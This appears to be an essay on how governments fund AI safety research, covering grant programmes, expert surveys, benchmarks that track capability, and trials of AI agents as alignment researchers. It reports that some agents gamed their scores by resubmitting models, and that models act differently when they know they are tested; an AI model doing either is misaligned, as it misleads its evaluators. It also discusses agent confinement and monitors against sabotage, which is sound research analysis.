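In February 2023 NSF opened a call for research on AI systems that developers could be highly confident were safe. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million for about 18 grants over two years. Researchers could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if they also tested their methods on a working system. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million towards the programme. The call followed a year of negotiation, according to a forum notice, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*. NSF barred Open Philanthropy's employees from taking part in any proposal, even unpaid.

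NSF also had a rule against one kind of capability spillover, and the Alignment Project had no such rule. NSF refused proposals that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance. A more accurate vision system makes a driverless car safer, for example, but car makers would pay for it anyway. The rule would have allowed a safety project that improved performance as a side effect, as the Stanford work on optimisers might.

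In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Researchers at Princeton set out to build a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when it is about to do something unsafe. A team at the University of Virginia planned to look for rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, and use them to improve the software. Only two of the 11 projects, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and Illinois, were mainly about AI that generates text or other content, although ChatGPT had been available for six months when applications closed.

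This may be partly because calls mostly attract people who already work near the topic, as Myers found. The terms of the call probably contributed too. Applicants had to state exactly what they meant by safety and how they would check it, which was easier for people who worked on machines that move. An engineer can specify that a car must stay two metres from every pedestrian, but nobody can define harmless advice that precisely.

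The second round closed in January 2024. That September, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reported an $800,000 award to two computer scientists at Illinois for monitoring and certifying large language models. NSF has since archived the call. The programme ended as planned after two rounds, just as its grants were beginning to fund research on the systems that now worry safety researchers most.

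NSF had said the programme would succeed if developers could explain why their systems were safe in unpredictable surroundings and support this with rigorous evidence. In June 2025 Alur (2025) and four colleagues, reporting on an NSF workshop about the science of safe AI, wrote that complex models still come with no safety guarantees. Some of the grants may run until 2028, and a programme of this size could hardly have produced such guarantees by itself. *Trust Issues*, from the Federation of American Scientists, put NSF's programmes on trustworthy AI, including one on fairness, at around $20 million a year. That was about 2.5 per cent of NSF's spending on AI research, though ordinary grants may also have paid for some safety work.

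### AI Forge and its fifteen challenges

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness against attack. DARPA was to lead it, with help from NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had been called the US AI Safety Institute until that June. Robustness against attack, which NSF had expressly excluded from its 2023 call, was now one of the three main subjects.

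DARPA's AI Forge programme funds university research for national security. *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 challenges, which DARPA plans to revise every six months. The challenges draw on a January 2026 workshop where eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies agreed on priorities. DARPA does not list university researchers among the participants, although they will do the research.

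| Subject | What DARPA wants researchers to develop |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Ways to find what causes a model's behaviour; to trace failures that follow a long series of steps; to explain models automatically; to reconstruct why an AI agent acted as it did; to check scientific results produced by AI |
| Control | Models that ask for help when unsure; records of where every component came from; secure confinement for agents; correction of agents while they run; tests that predict how agents will behave in use |
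| Robustness against attack | Resistance to tampered training data; defences against attackers that adapt; protection for groups of agents; safe learning after release; credible measures of robustness |

Much of this is alignment research under another name. The first control challenge concerns models that pursue the wrong goal, either because developers rewarded the wrong thing or because what a model learned in training fails in a new situation. Another is to confine an agent even if its goals differ from its operator's, much as HACMS confined a drone's camera software. DARPA also warns that automatic explanations can be fluent but false, as Turpin and colleagues found with chatbots.

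DARPA mostly leaves the approach open, since each challenge is a broad question with some suggested methods. In one challenge, however, DARPA takes the position that the benefits of letting a military system keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make such learning secure. A researcher who suspects that nobody can make it secure enough would find it hard to propose a project to investigate that suspicion. The challenge on scientific discovery is mainly about checking the work of AI systems that do science, but DARPA also wants to advance the systems themselves, so it intends some capability spillover.

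DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is plausible for some, such as stopping an agent from carrying secrets between networks with different classification levels. It is less plausible for correcting agents while they run or defending them against manipulation, because any company that sells agents to banks needs both. The eight companies that helped draw up the list also had reason to prefer problems whose solutions they could sell. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's web page, tells the companies that they can draw on the country's best university researchers and gain credibility in national security. The programme's hypothesis is that research on these subjects will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and government.

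Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, administers the competition. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the site where universities apply, describes the stages. Teams first submit a five-page abstract. A governing council chooses some of them to present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners, who get 12 months to produce a demonstration. Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Other foreign researchers can join but need approval before the pitch. The Alignment Project, by contrast, accepted applicants from any country.

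Each university may submit only one abstract per round. If one university has eight groups with good ideas and four other universities have one each, the council sees only five of the 12 ideas, because the large university has to drop seven. The limit saves reviewers' time and gives smaller universities a better chance. But it also moves much of the selection to university administrators, who may know little about AI safety and have good reason to submit whatever seems most likely to win.

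In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, programme manager Marge (2026) told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round's limit was $1.5 million, excluding computing, which teams request separately. DARPA promises access to advanced models and computing time, and wants winners to release their results under open-source licences, so other safety researchers should be able to use them.

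NSF's largest safety grants also came to $1.5 million, but over four years. AI Forge therefore pays four times as much per year and stops after one. That may be enough to build and test a new form of confinement, but it is a poor fit for finding what causes a model's behaviour, because the most useful methods may fail for a year or two before they work. DARPA describes the projects as high-risk, but Manso's model predicts that researchers who must show a result after 12 months will choose methods they already know. A year is also too short to fund a doctorate, so the programme will mostly employ people who are already trained.

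DARPA's first request for information drew nearly 130 responses. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, the first round had closed by late August 2026, but the company's site showed no active projects then. DARPA's page still listed no awards in late October, so there is no research to judge yet.

### X-Labs and the new golden age

The American government has much more money for a different experiment, X-Labs. In May 2026 NSF announced $1.5 billion over ten years for these independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, each of which works on one scientific problem. The members work full time, and NSF pays them as they reach milestones, under a flexible type of contract that avoids the usual grant process, as R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough* explains.

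NSF chooses the topics for X-Labs. It began with scientific instruments and quantum systems, and in September it completed the list for 2026 with "Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems", "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". None of the titles refers to safety, though a team working on robots might also do some safety research. X-Labs will cost an average of $150 million a year, 15 times what NSF offered for safe AI in 2023 and 2024.

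Some safety research would suit this form of funding. For example, 20 engineers could spend five years building a shared collection of sabotage attempts for testing monitors, or verified software for confining AI agents. Such projects are too large for a doctoral student and would earn little credit from journals, but NSF could easily set milestones for them. To fund them, NSF would only have to add a topic to next year's list.

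X-Labs fit the ideas in the White House report *Science: A New Golden Age*, which NSF calls the first comprehensive rethinking of American science and technology in more than 80 years. A natural comparison is Vannevar Bush's 1945 report. Bush wanted scientists, mostly in universities, to choose the problems and approaches. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants a "portfolio" that includes fast grants for exploring ideas and longer support for work that needs it. NSF has adopted the same principle and says that an award's structure should match the nature of the work.

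This principle is sensible, and the evidence on pilots and long awards supports it, but it covers only the form of payment, not who decides what to study. NSF gives three aims for the programmes that will follow the report, none of which is to make AI safer: better ways of judging and supporting science, the use of "super intelligence" to speed up discovery, and support for exceptional young researchers. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Offers Up to $100K in Funding for Presidential AI Challenge* (2026).

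The government's largest recent funding pledge has the same emphasis. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, describes money for using AI as a scientific tool, at a time when total federal research funding is due to fall. Scientists who use AI heavily may discover some of its faults, but they have little reason to study faults that do not affect their own experiments.

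### Canada's two streams

In November 2024, Canada announced an AI safety institute with C$50 million over five years and split its research by who chooses the questions. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, works on problems set by the government. CIFAR, an institute that had backed Geoffrey Hinton's group, received about C$27 million to fund projects that researchers propose themselves. Ministers can therefore request urgent research without redirecting those projects.

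In February 2026 CIFAR added four projects to its programme as part of the international coalition behind Britain's Alignment Project, bringing its total to sixteen. Each new project will receive C$165,000 for a year, with computing time, expert advice and a possible second year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million times, a tester who tries 100,000 questions has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. To be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below one in a million, she would need about three million answers without a failure. Jiang plans to use statistical tools designed for rare events, which researchers seldom apply to language models. One such method breaks the event into steps. Suppose a dangerous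 answer requires three steps, each with a one in 100 chance of following the one before it. The tester can estimate the probability of each step from a few thousand trials, starting each set from cases where the previous step has happened, and multiply the results to get one in a million.

Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto will use simulated data from particle physics to study how AI systems learn. Because he knows exactly how the data were generated, he can check whether a model has learned the real pattern behind them or only a similar one. Both researchers can start from methods they already know, which should limit the pivot penalty.

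Three of the four project leaders, including Jiang, already hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are long-term awards to individual researchers. They can therefore keep working on a promising idea after the grant ends, which makes one-year funding less of a problem. But they might have done some of this research anyway with their existing money.

### Grants, contracts and institutes elsewhere

The European Union pays for safety research through grants and contracts. Horizon Europe, its main research programme, publishes calls for proposals on set themes, and outside experts score the proposals. In 2022 the programme granted about €7.5 million to the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of 26 universities, institutes and companies led by CISPA, a German information security research centre. The network's members work on proving that AI systems are robust, protecting the data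 that systems learn from, and keeping people in control.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, buys research for its own use. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million over three years to help it assess dangers including biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

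These contracts are small, but they can fund evidence that a product is dangerous, which hardly anyone else will pay for. A regulator needs that evidence to act against a company, and it has a reason to check that the tests work, since the company may challenge them in court. But it also needs tests it can use soon, so it is unlikely to fund ideas that may take ten years to succeed.

Several Asian governments have preferred to set up institutes. Singapore gave S$50 million to a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and made the centre its AI safety institute two years later. In 2024, Japan opened an institute within its information technology agency, and South Korea opened one within a national electronics laboratory. Both have concentrated on testing and guidance. Such institutes give officials expert advice quickly, but they do little for a university researcher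 with an unusual idea unless they also offer grants.

In 2025 Singapore also hosted more than 100 specialists from 11 countries, who agreed on a list of safety research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus. The participants included people from the United States and China, so the list may help governments that distrust each other find subjects to cooperate on. But it came without a budget, as did the Royal Society's list of neglected subjects in 1945.

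China's spending is the hardest to estimate. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a programme with that word in its title may be about accidents, hackers or the control of political content. Some programmes also combine safety with capability. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, for instance, has a major programme on AI methods that are both explainable and more general. In 2025 several leading universities and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing organisations that looks from abroad like other countries' AI safety institutes. Its creation does not show that the state is spending more on safety.

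### Who names the problem, and for what purpose

| Programme | Who names the problem | Main stated aim | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF | Safe AI systems | $20m over two years |
| AI Forge | DARPA, with companies and security agencies | National security and adoption of AI | Up to $1.5m per project in the first round |
| NSF's X-Labs | NSF | Scientific breakthroughs | $1.5bn over ten years, with no topic on safety |
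| CIFAR's four joint projects | The researchers, within alignment | Alignment | C$165,000 per project for one year |
| European Lighthouse | The European Commission, in broad terms | Secure and safe AI | About €7.5m |
| EU AI Office contracts | The AI Office | Enforcing the AI Act | About €9m over three years |
| Singapore's institute | The government and the institute | Trust in digital technology | S$50m |

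Only the four Canadian projects have alignment as their main stated aim. A programme's main aim matters less for which subjects it studies than for whether it seeks unwelcome findings. AI Forge includes several questions that any alignment researcher would recognise, but a programme meant to speed up the adoption of AI has no obvious use for a finding that the armed forces should wait five years before adopting it, and its managers may not ask for one. The AI Office's contracts could pay for such evidence about a commercial model, but the AI Act does not cover military systems.

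### When a government changes its priorities

A programme's aim can also change during a research project. NSF funded its 2023 programme through "standard grants", for which it normally sets aside the whole sum at the start. This protects researchers if the budget shrinks the following year, but not if NSF cancels their grants. FedScoop reports that under the current administration NSF has tried to cancel funding it had already awarded.

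Social scientists have been hit harder. Muyskens (2026), in *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*, reports that researchers went to court on 9 November over the planned closure of an NSF office that funds 64 per cent of American research in their fields. A safety programme is much smaller and would be easier to close. Its researchers could look for philanthropic money, but their students might lose funding halfway through a doctorate.

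The November 2026 elections may give Congress more control over science funding. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports that Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the House science committee, wants laws that state more exactly how agencies must spend their money. She also plans to examine the role of political appointees in choosing grants. Stricter laws would make it harder for an administration to drop a safety programme that Congress had approved, but also harder for a manager to stop a project and move the money, as ARIA did with the £18 million competition. Congress could preserve that flexibility by fixing the total for safety research and leaving the choice of projects to the agency.

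Congress had not agreed on next year's funding by mid-November and has until 11 December to do so. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that senators responsible for the budget proposed a modest increase for NSF, unlike their counterparts in the House. The campaign group Stand Up for Science Foundation warns in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that rules to stop agencies from delaying or redirecting the money are also unsettled. DARPA's budget is in a separate defence bill, which may give AI Forge some protection from this dispute.

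Facilities with many uses seem to survive a change of priorities better than programmes with one aim. In 2024 the Biden administration presented a pilot scheme, which gave researchers computing time, as a way to develop safe, secure and trustworthy AI, as Drexel Magazine's *Matthew Stamm and Edward Kim* describes. The scheme still exists, and in October 2026 NSF offered access to people running teams in a school competition that the First Lady had launched. Safety researchers can still use the computers, but they compete for time with people whose work fits the new priorities better.

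International funding could make safety research less dependent on one government. Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2023 that several democracies jointly support a network of independent, non-profit laboratories, partly so that no single organisation would control the most powerful systems. The stability of such a network would depend on its rules. Suppose that three governments share the cost of a project, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of withdrawing within five years. If the project needs all three, it has a 66 per cent chance of losing its funding. If any one of them can keep a smaller version going, the chance of the project ending falls to about 3 per cent.

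Joint funding can also save a small country the cost of running its own competition. But every partner then depends on the same few reviewers, and if they dislike an idea, no partner will fund it. The partners could share the applications but choose separately, so Canada might still fund a proposal that Britain rejected. Choosing separately would also leave them less exposed when one partner leaves. AISI closed the Alignment Project to new applicants within months of CIFAR's announcement. CIFAR can still extend its four projects for a second year, but to find new projects it will need another partner or its own call.

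## Surveys of researchers and measures of what safety research produces

A government that funds work on a specific problem has to choose that problem, and the cheapest way to do so is to survey researchers. Later it will want to know what its funding produced. Measures of output should show this, but in AI safety they often measure something else.

### What specialists would fund

O'Brien and colleagues say their survey is the first to give each area of technical safety research a numerical rating. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written well-known papers in those areas, and 53 replied. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance, meaning how far a solution would cut the risk of severe harm, and for tractability, meaning what $10 million could achieve in two years. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied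 the two averages to get a score out of 25, which they call promise.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
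| Controlling access to a model's internal numbers | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| Designing AI systems that people can verify | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 |
| Studying the mathematics of how training converges | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Six of the ten areas ranked most promising involve better tests for dangerous abilities, while the theory of how neural networks learn ranked last. The definition of tractability made this result more likely, because theoretical work seldom makes measurable progress in two years.

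The survey can distinguish the top of the list from the bottom, but not the first area from the tenth. Even where specialists agreed most, their ratings of importance had a variance of about 0.4. At that variance, two areas with four ratings each would have to differ by about 0.9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and all fifteen leading areas scored between 4 and 5 for importance. Respondents may also have favoured their own subjects, which O'Brien and colleagues could not check because the answers were anonymous. They dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, including tests of whether AI can automate AI research and all the areas on privacy and fairness.

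The averages also hide disagreement. Specialists were most divided over research on AI systems that people can verify, the kind behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Ratings of its importance had a variance of 2.6 on a five-point scale, which means that some specialists rated it very highly and others thought it close to useless. A funder that followed the averages would not fund it, but a programme manager who agreed with its supporters might devote a whole programme to it.

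O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger sums, spent over two to five years, for security engineering. This includes controlling access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), checking that nobody has tampered with its hardware or software, and keeping its computations confidential. Such work needs several kinds of engineer and expensive equipment, so $10 million would fund little of it. States can afford more, but AI companies already have a reason to stop rivals from stealing their models. Before paying for this work, a state should find out how much of it the companies would do anyway.

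### What researchers say they would do

Other surveys cover researchers' own plans. In one that Gross and Bergstrom cite, most winners of Fast Grants, a private scheme for urgent Covid-19 research, said they would change their research a lot if they could spend their existing funding as they liked.

These scientists had just benefited from a flexible scheme, so they were likely to favor flexible funding, and "a lot" can mean anything from a new method to a new subject. The Howard Hughes investigators did move into new topics when they had such freedom, which gives the answers some support. But scientists who want to change direction may not want to work on the topics a government chooses. Myers found that scientists seldom applied to calls far from their past work, even when the sums were large. If half of a country's mathematicians said in a survey that they would consider alignment research,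 a ministry could not infer how many would apply.

Surveys are better at identifying the obstacles researchers face. When O'Brien and colleagues asked open questions about obstacles, five of the 31 people who favoured work on dangerous abilities wrote that the main one was a lack of money to hire good people. A funder could also test cheaply whether researchers follow their stated plans. It could ask every applicant for 200 words on what they would do with the same grant and no conditions, then release a few winners, chosen by lot, from their original proposals. Within three years it would know whether those researchers had done what they said, and whether they had moved further from their proposals than the other winners.

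### What a count of papers leaves out

Most of the studies of other sciences in earlier sections measured papers, citations or patents, which work less well as measures of AI safety research. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in a report on its own website. Petri is free software that tests a model by holding simulated conversations with it. Other researchers use both, but a count of journal articles would miss them, along with the long reports that companies publish with new models. Including company reports and online posts would inflate the count, because nobody has reviewed most of them and a company can split one result into several announcements.

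Citations show which work other researchers find useful, but a finding that persuades one company to delay a product may rarely be cited. Patents are a worse measure, because a funder that wants every developer to adopt a safety method will usually ask the inventors to give it away.

Safety's share of AI research is also hard to interpret. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research published from 2017 to 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of that period, so the figure is a poor guide to the field today. The share can also fall while safety research grows. If a field publishes 100,000 papers a year, 2,000 of them on safety, and later publishes 200,000, with 3,000 on safety, the share drops from 2 to 1.5 per cent even though the number of safety papers has risen by half.

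AI systems that write papers will make counting papers less useful. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that a developer can submit many machine-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

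### When a safety score measures capability

A funder could look at benchmarks instead of papers, and check whether AI models are scoring better on safety. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether a better score on a safety benchmark shows that a model is safer or only that it is more capable. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

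They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This sum, which they call the capabilities score, accounted for 71 per cent of the variation between models. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

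1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that the five most capable models, in order, come second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a safety benchmark. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 per cent.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
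|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
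| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the first three benchmarks in the table are hardly distinguishable from tests of ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that the same was true of around half the safety benchmarks they examined. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model. At the other end of the table, more capable models were more sycophantic and contained more information about weapons.

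Small differences in how researchers score a model can determine whether they measure its honesty about uncertainty or its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence, while another is right 90 per cent of the time and always states 90 per cent. Each model's stated confidence matches its accuracy exactly. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. Someone comparing these scores would think the second model was more honest about its uncertainty, when it is only more accurate. Across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for a measure that leaves accuracy out.

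A safety property that correlates highly with capability can still be important, but Ren and colleagues infer that larger models will probably solve such problems anyway, so safety researchers should work on those that persist or get worse. That is a sensible use of scarce researchers if the trend continues, but the correlation comes from models built by 2024 and may not hold for later ones. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment scores among 21 models, which shrank to −0.16 when 19 newer models were added. In the same study, half of the models tested for jailbreaks refused every harmful request, so that benchmark could no longer distinguish among them.

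Safety benchmarks can also give conflicting results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and compared those with the same label. Tests of the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order, but for tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two rankings was often close to zero or negative. The paper does not treat this as proof of bad design, because a word like "bias" may cover several different things. It is still a problem for funders, because a grantee who can choose the benchmark can choose the one that makes the project look best.

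Even a well-designed benchmark may not predict how a model behaves in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and act differently. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that safety depends on what a system could do in the world as well as how it answers. However well its developers trained it, GPT-5 may therefore be judged less safe than GPT-2, a weak model from 2019 that cannot help anyone design a weapon.

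### Screening grants for capability spillover

Apart from the measurement problem of benchmarks that rise with capability, safety research can make AI systems more powerful, which is called capability spillover. Alignment researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and companies then used it to turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. One of O'Brien's respondents had the same worry about the area at the top of the list, forecasting which abilities larger models will have, because anyone who can do this also knows which models are worth building.

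Ren and colleagues give funders another reason to look closely, which is that researchers can win grants by describing capability work as safety work. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a screen. A fund would measure each project's correlation with capability, by Ren's method, and pay only for projects below a published limit. In Kapelko's model a share of the fund's money leaks into capabilities and the rest speeds up safety research. In the simpler version of the model, safety can win the race only if that share is below

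A / (A + B).

A is larger if money buys safety progress efficiently and if dangerous systems are still far off. B is larger if much safety work remains and if leaked money greatly speeds up capabilities. A bigger fund stops helping once leakage exceeds 50 per cent if A and B are equal, or 20 per cent if B is four times A.

The result is a useful warning against judging a safety budget by its size, but the screen would not work as proposed. Ren's correlation describes how a benchmark ranks existing models, not what share of a grant makes future models more powerful. A philosopher who writes better ethics questions may produce a benchmark that correlates highly with capability without improving any model. An engineer working on jailbreaks, where the correlation is low, may find a training method that improves models at everything. Many projects would also have no score. Ren and colleagues left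 out research on models' inner workings because it had no established benchmarks, and Kapelko accepts that there is no agreed test for whether such research helps safety more than capability.

For now a funder has to rely on judgement, as the National Science Foundation did when it refused proposals that made systems safer mainly by making them work better. A funder could judge more consistently by asking every applicant and reviewer who would pay for the result if the state did not, and how much sooner companies would gain an ability because of the project. Some spillover is tolerable if companies would have gained the ability a month later without the project. If it would have taken them another year, the funder might still pay for the work but agree beforehand that part of it will stay private.

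### AI systems as safety researchers

Two studies from summer 2026 assigned research to AI agents running on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and got nearly opposite results.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to correct ten known faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, and its overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a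 third therefore scored zero, which discouraged the agents from concentrating on the easiest test. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the agents' leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent. The released version, which had all of Anthropic's own alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

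Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every fault, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Some agents tried to exploit this randomness by resubmitting the same model for a better score. A monitor found cheating, mostly of this kind, in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 methods, but none of those methods became a reported result.

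Kirgis and colleagues, who include staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave an AI agent six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with $3,000 for using the AI model and further credits for chips. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions. They gave the agent's two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they failed at deciding what to do with it. They tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets, presented weak negative results as findings, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results. Two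 papers are a tiny sample, and the authors knew they were marking a machine's work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

The difference between the two studies fits the distinction between research that has a test of success and research that doesn't. Chen's agents received a score within the hour, while Kirgis's had to judge their own progress. Many of the problems that specialists consider important but intractable also lack such a test, and more computing power would not provide one.

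A convincing paper that is wrong is worse than one that is obviously bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Geoffrey Irving co-wrote, argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in a system that is not aligned. Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss a fifth of errors independently, fewer than one error in 100 will get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, as copies of one model might, one in five will.

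### People or computing

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, not counting the chips that train the models, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 and produce about 150 methods. Having a researcher spend two hours checking each method would cost another $45,000. In practice a team would check only the methods that scored best on the benchmarks, which is safe only if those scores identify the right methods.

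This suggests that a state should pay for computing where a trustworthy test already exists, and for people to build tests where none does. Building tests is the better use of public money. AI companies want to correct known faults in their products and have far more computing than any ministry, so they will probably automate that work themselves, as ARIA assumed when it dropped its own machine-learning team. They have less reason to build tests that their products might fail. Training fellowships should also teach newcomers to notice misleading results, since that skill will make them harder to replace than people who can only carry out experiments designed by others, which agents already do cheaply.

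The best balance between salaries and computing could shift quickly, which is a reason not to fix it for five years. A funder could let grantees move money between the two without asking permission. It could also repeat Kirgis's experiment each year on a few of its own grants, giving AI agents the grant's research question and asking the grantees to grade the agents' answers before publishing their own. When grantees start learning from the agents' papers, the funder would know to buy more computing.

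### Measures to agree before the grant

A funder that chooses its measures after seeing the results will nearly always find a success. A useless project with a 5 per cent chance of looking good on each of ten unrelated measures has a 40 per cent chance of looking good on at least one. Chen's agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw its score, and could not change it afterwards. A public funder could ask its grantees to do the same.

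| Kind of project | Measure to agree at the start | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor or training method | Its score on a secret test and on a model released after the grant began | The gain disappears on either |
| A test for a dangerous ability | How well it predicts what people achieve with the model in a realistic trial | Models that fail the test still help people in the trial |
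| An experiment on a disputed question | How far it changes specialists' forecasts | The forecasts stay where they were |
| A theory or proof | Whether other groups build on it within five years | Only its authors use it |

For the first two kinds, the funder or an independent laboratory has to hold the secret test and run the trial, because a grantee who has seen the questions can train for them. Grantees should also report the exact version of each model they studied and how they obtained its answers, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes for academic studies of AI capabilities. Without those details, nobody can tell two years later whether a method stopped working or was never tried on a comparable model. Measuring general ability before and after would show some kinds of capability spillover at little extra cost.

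Forecasts are useful in a field where specialists disagree because they can show whether a project reduced the disagreement. Suppose ten specialists estimate the chance that a monitor built for one company's model will catch sabotage by another company's model. Five say 20 per cent and five say 80. If all ten say about 30 per cent after reading the results, the project has settled most of the disagreement, even though the answer is discouraging and the monitor is useless. If the funder had counted only working monitors, the project would have been judged a failure. Specialists can also agree on something false, so the funder should choose questions that a later experiment can check.

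There is no good early measure of theoretical work. If a funder demands one, theorists will produce whatever the funder counts. The funder would do better to check each year that they are working seriously, and to judge the results after other people have had time to use them. It would need to reserve some money, perhaps 2 per cent of each grant, for an assessment after the grant ends. The assessors should apply the same measures to a few applicants who narrowly missed an award, to estimate what difference the funding made.
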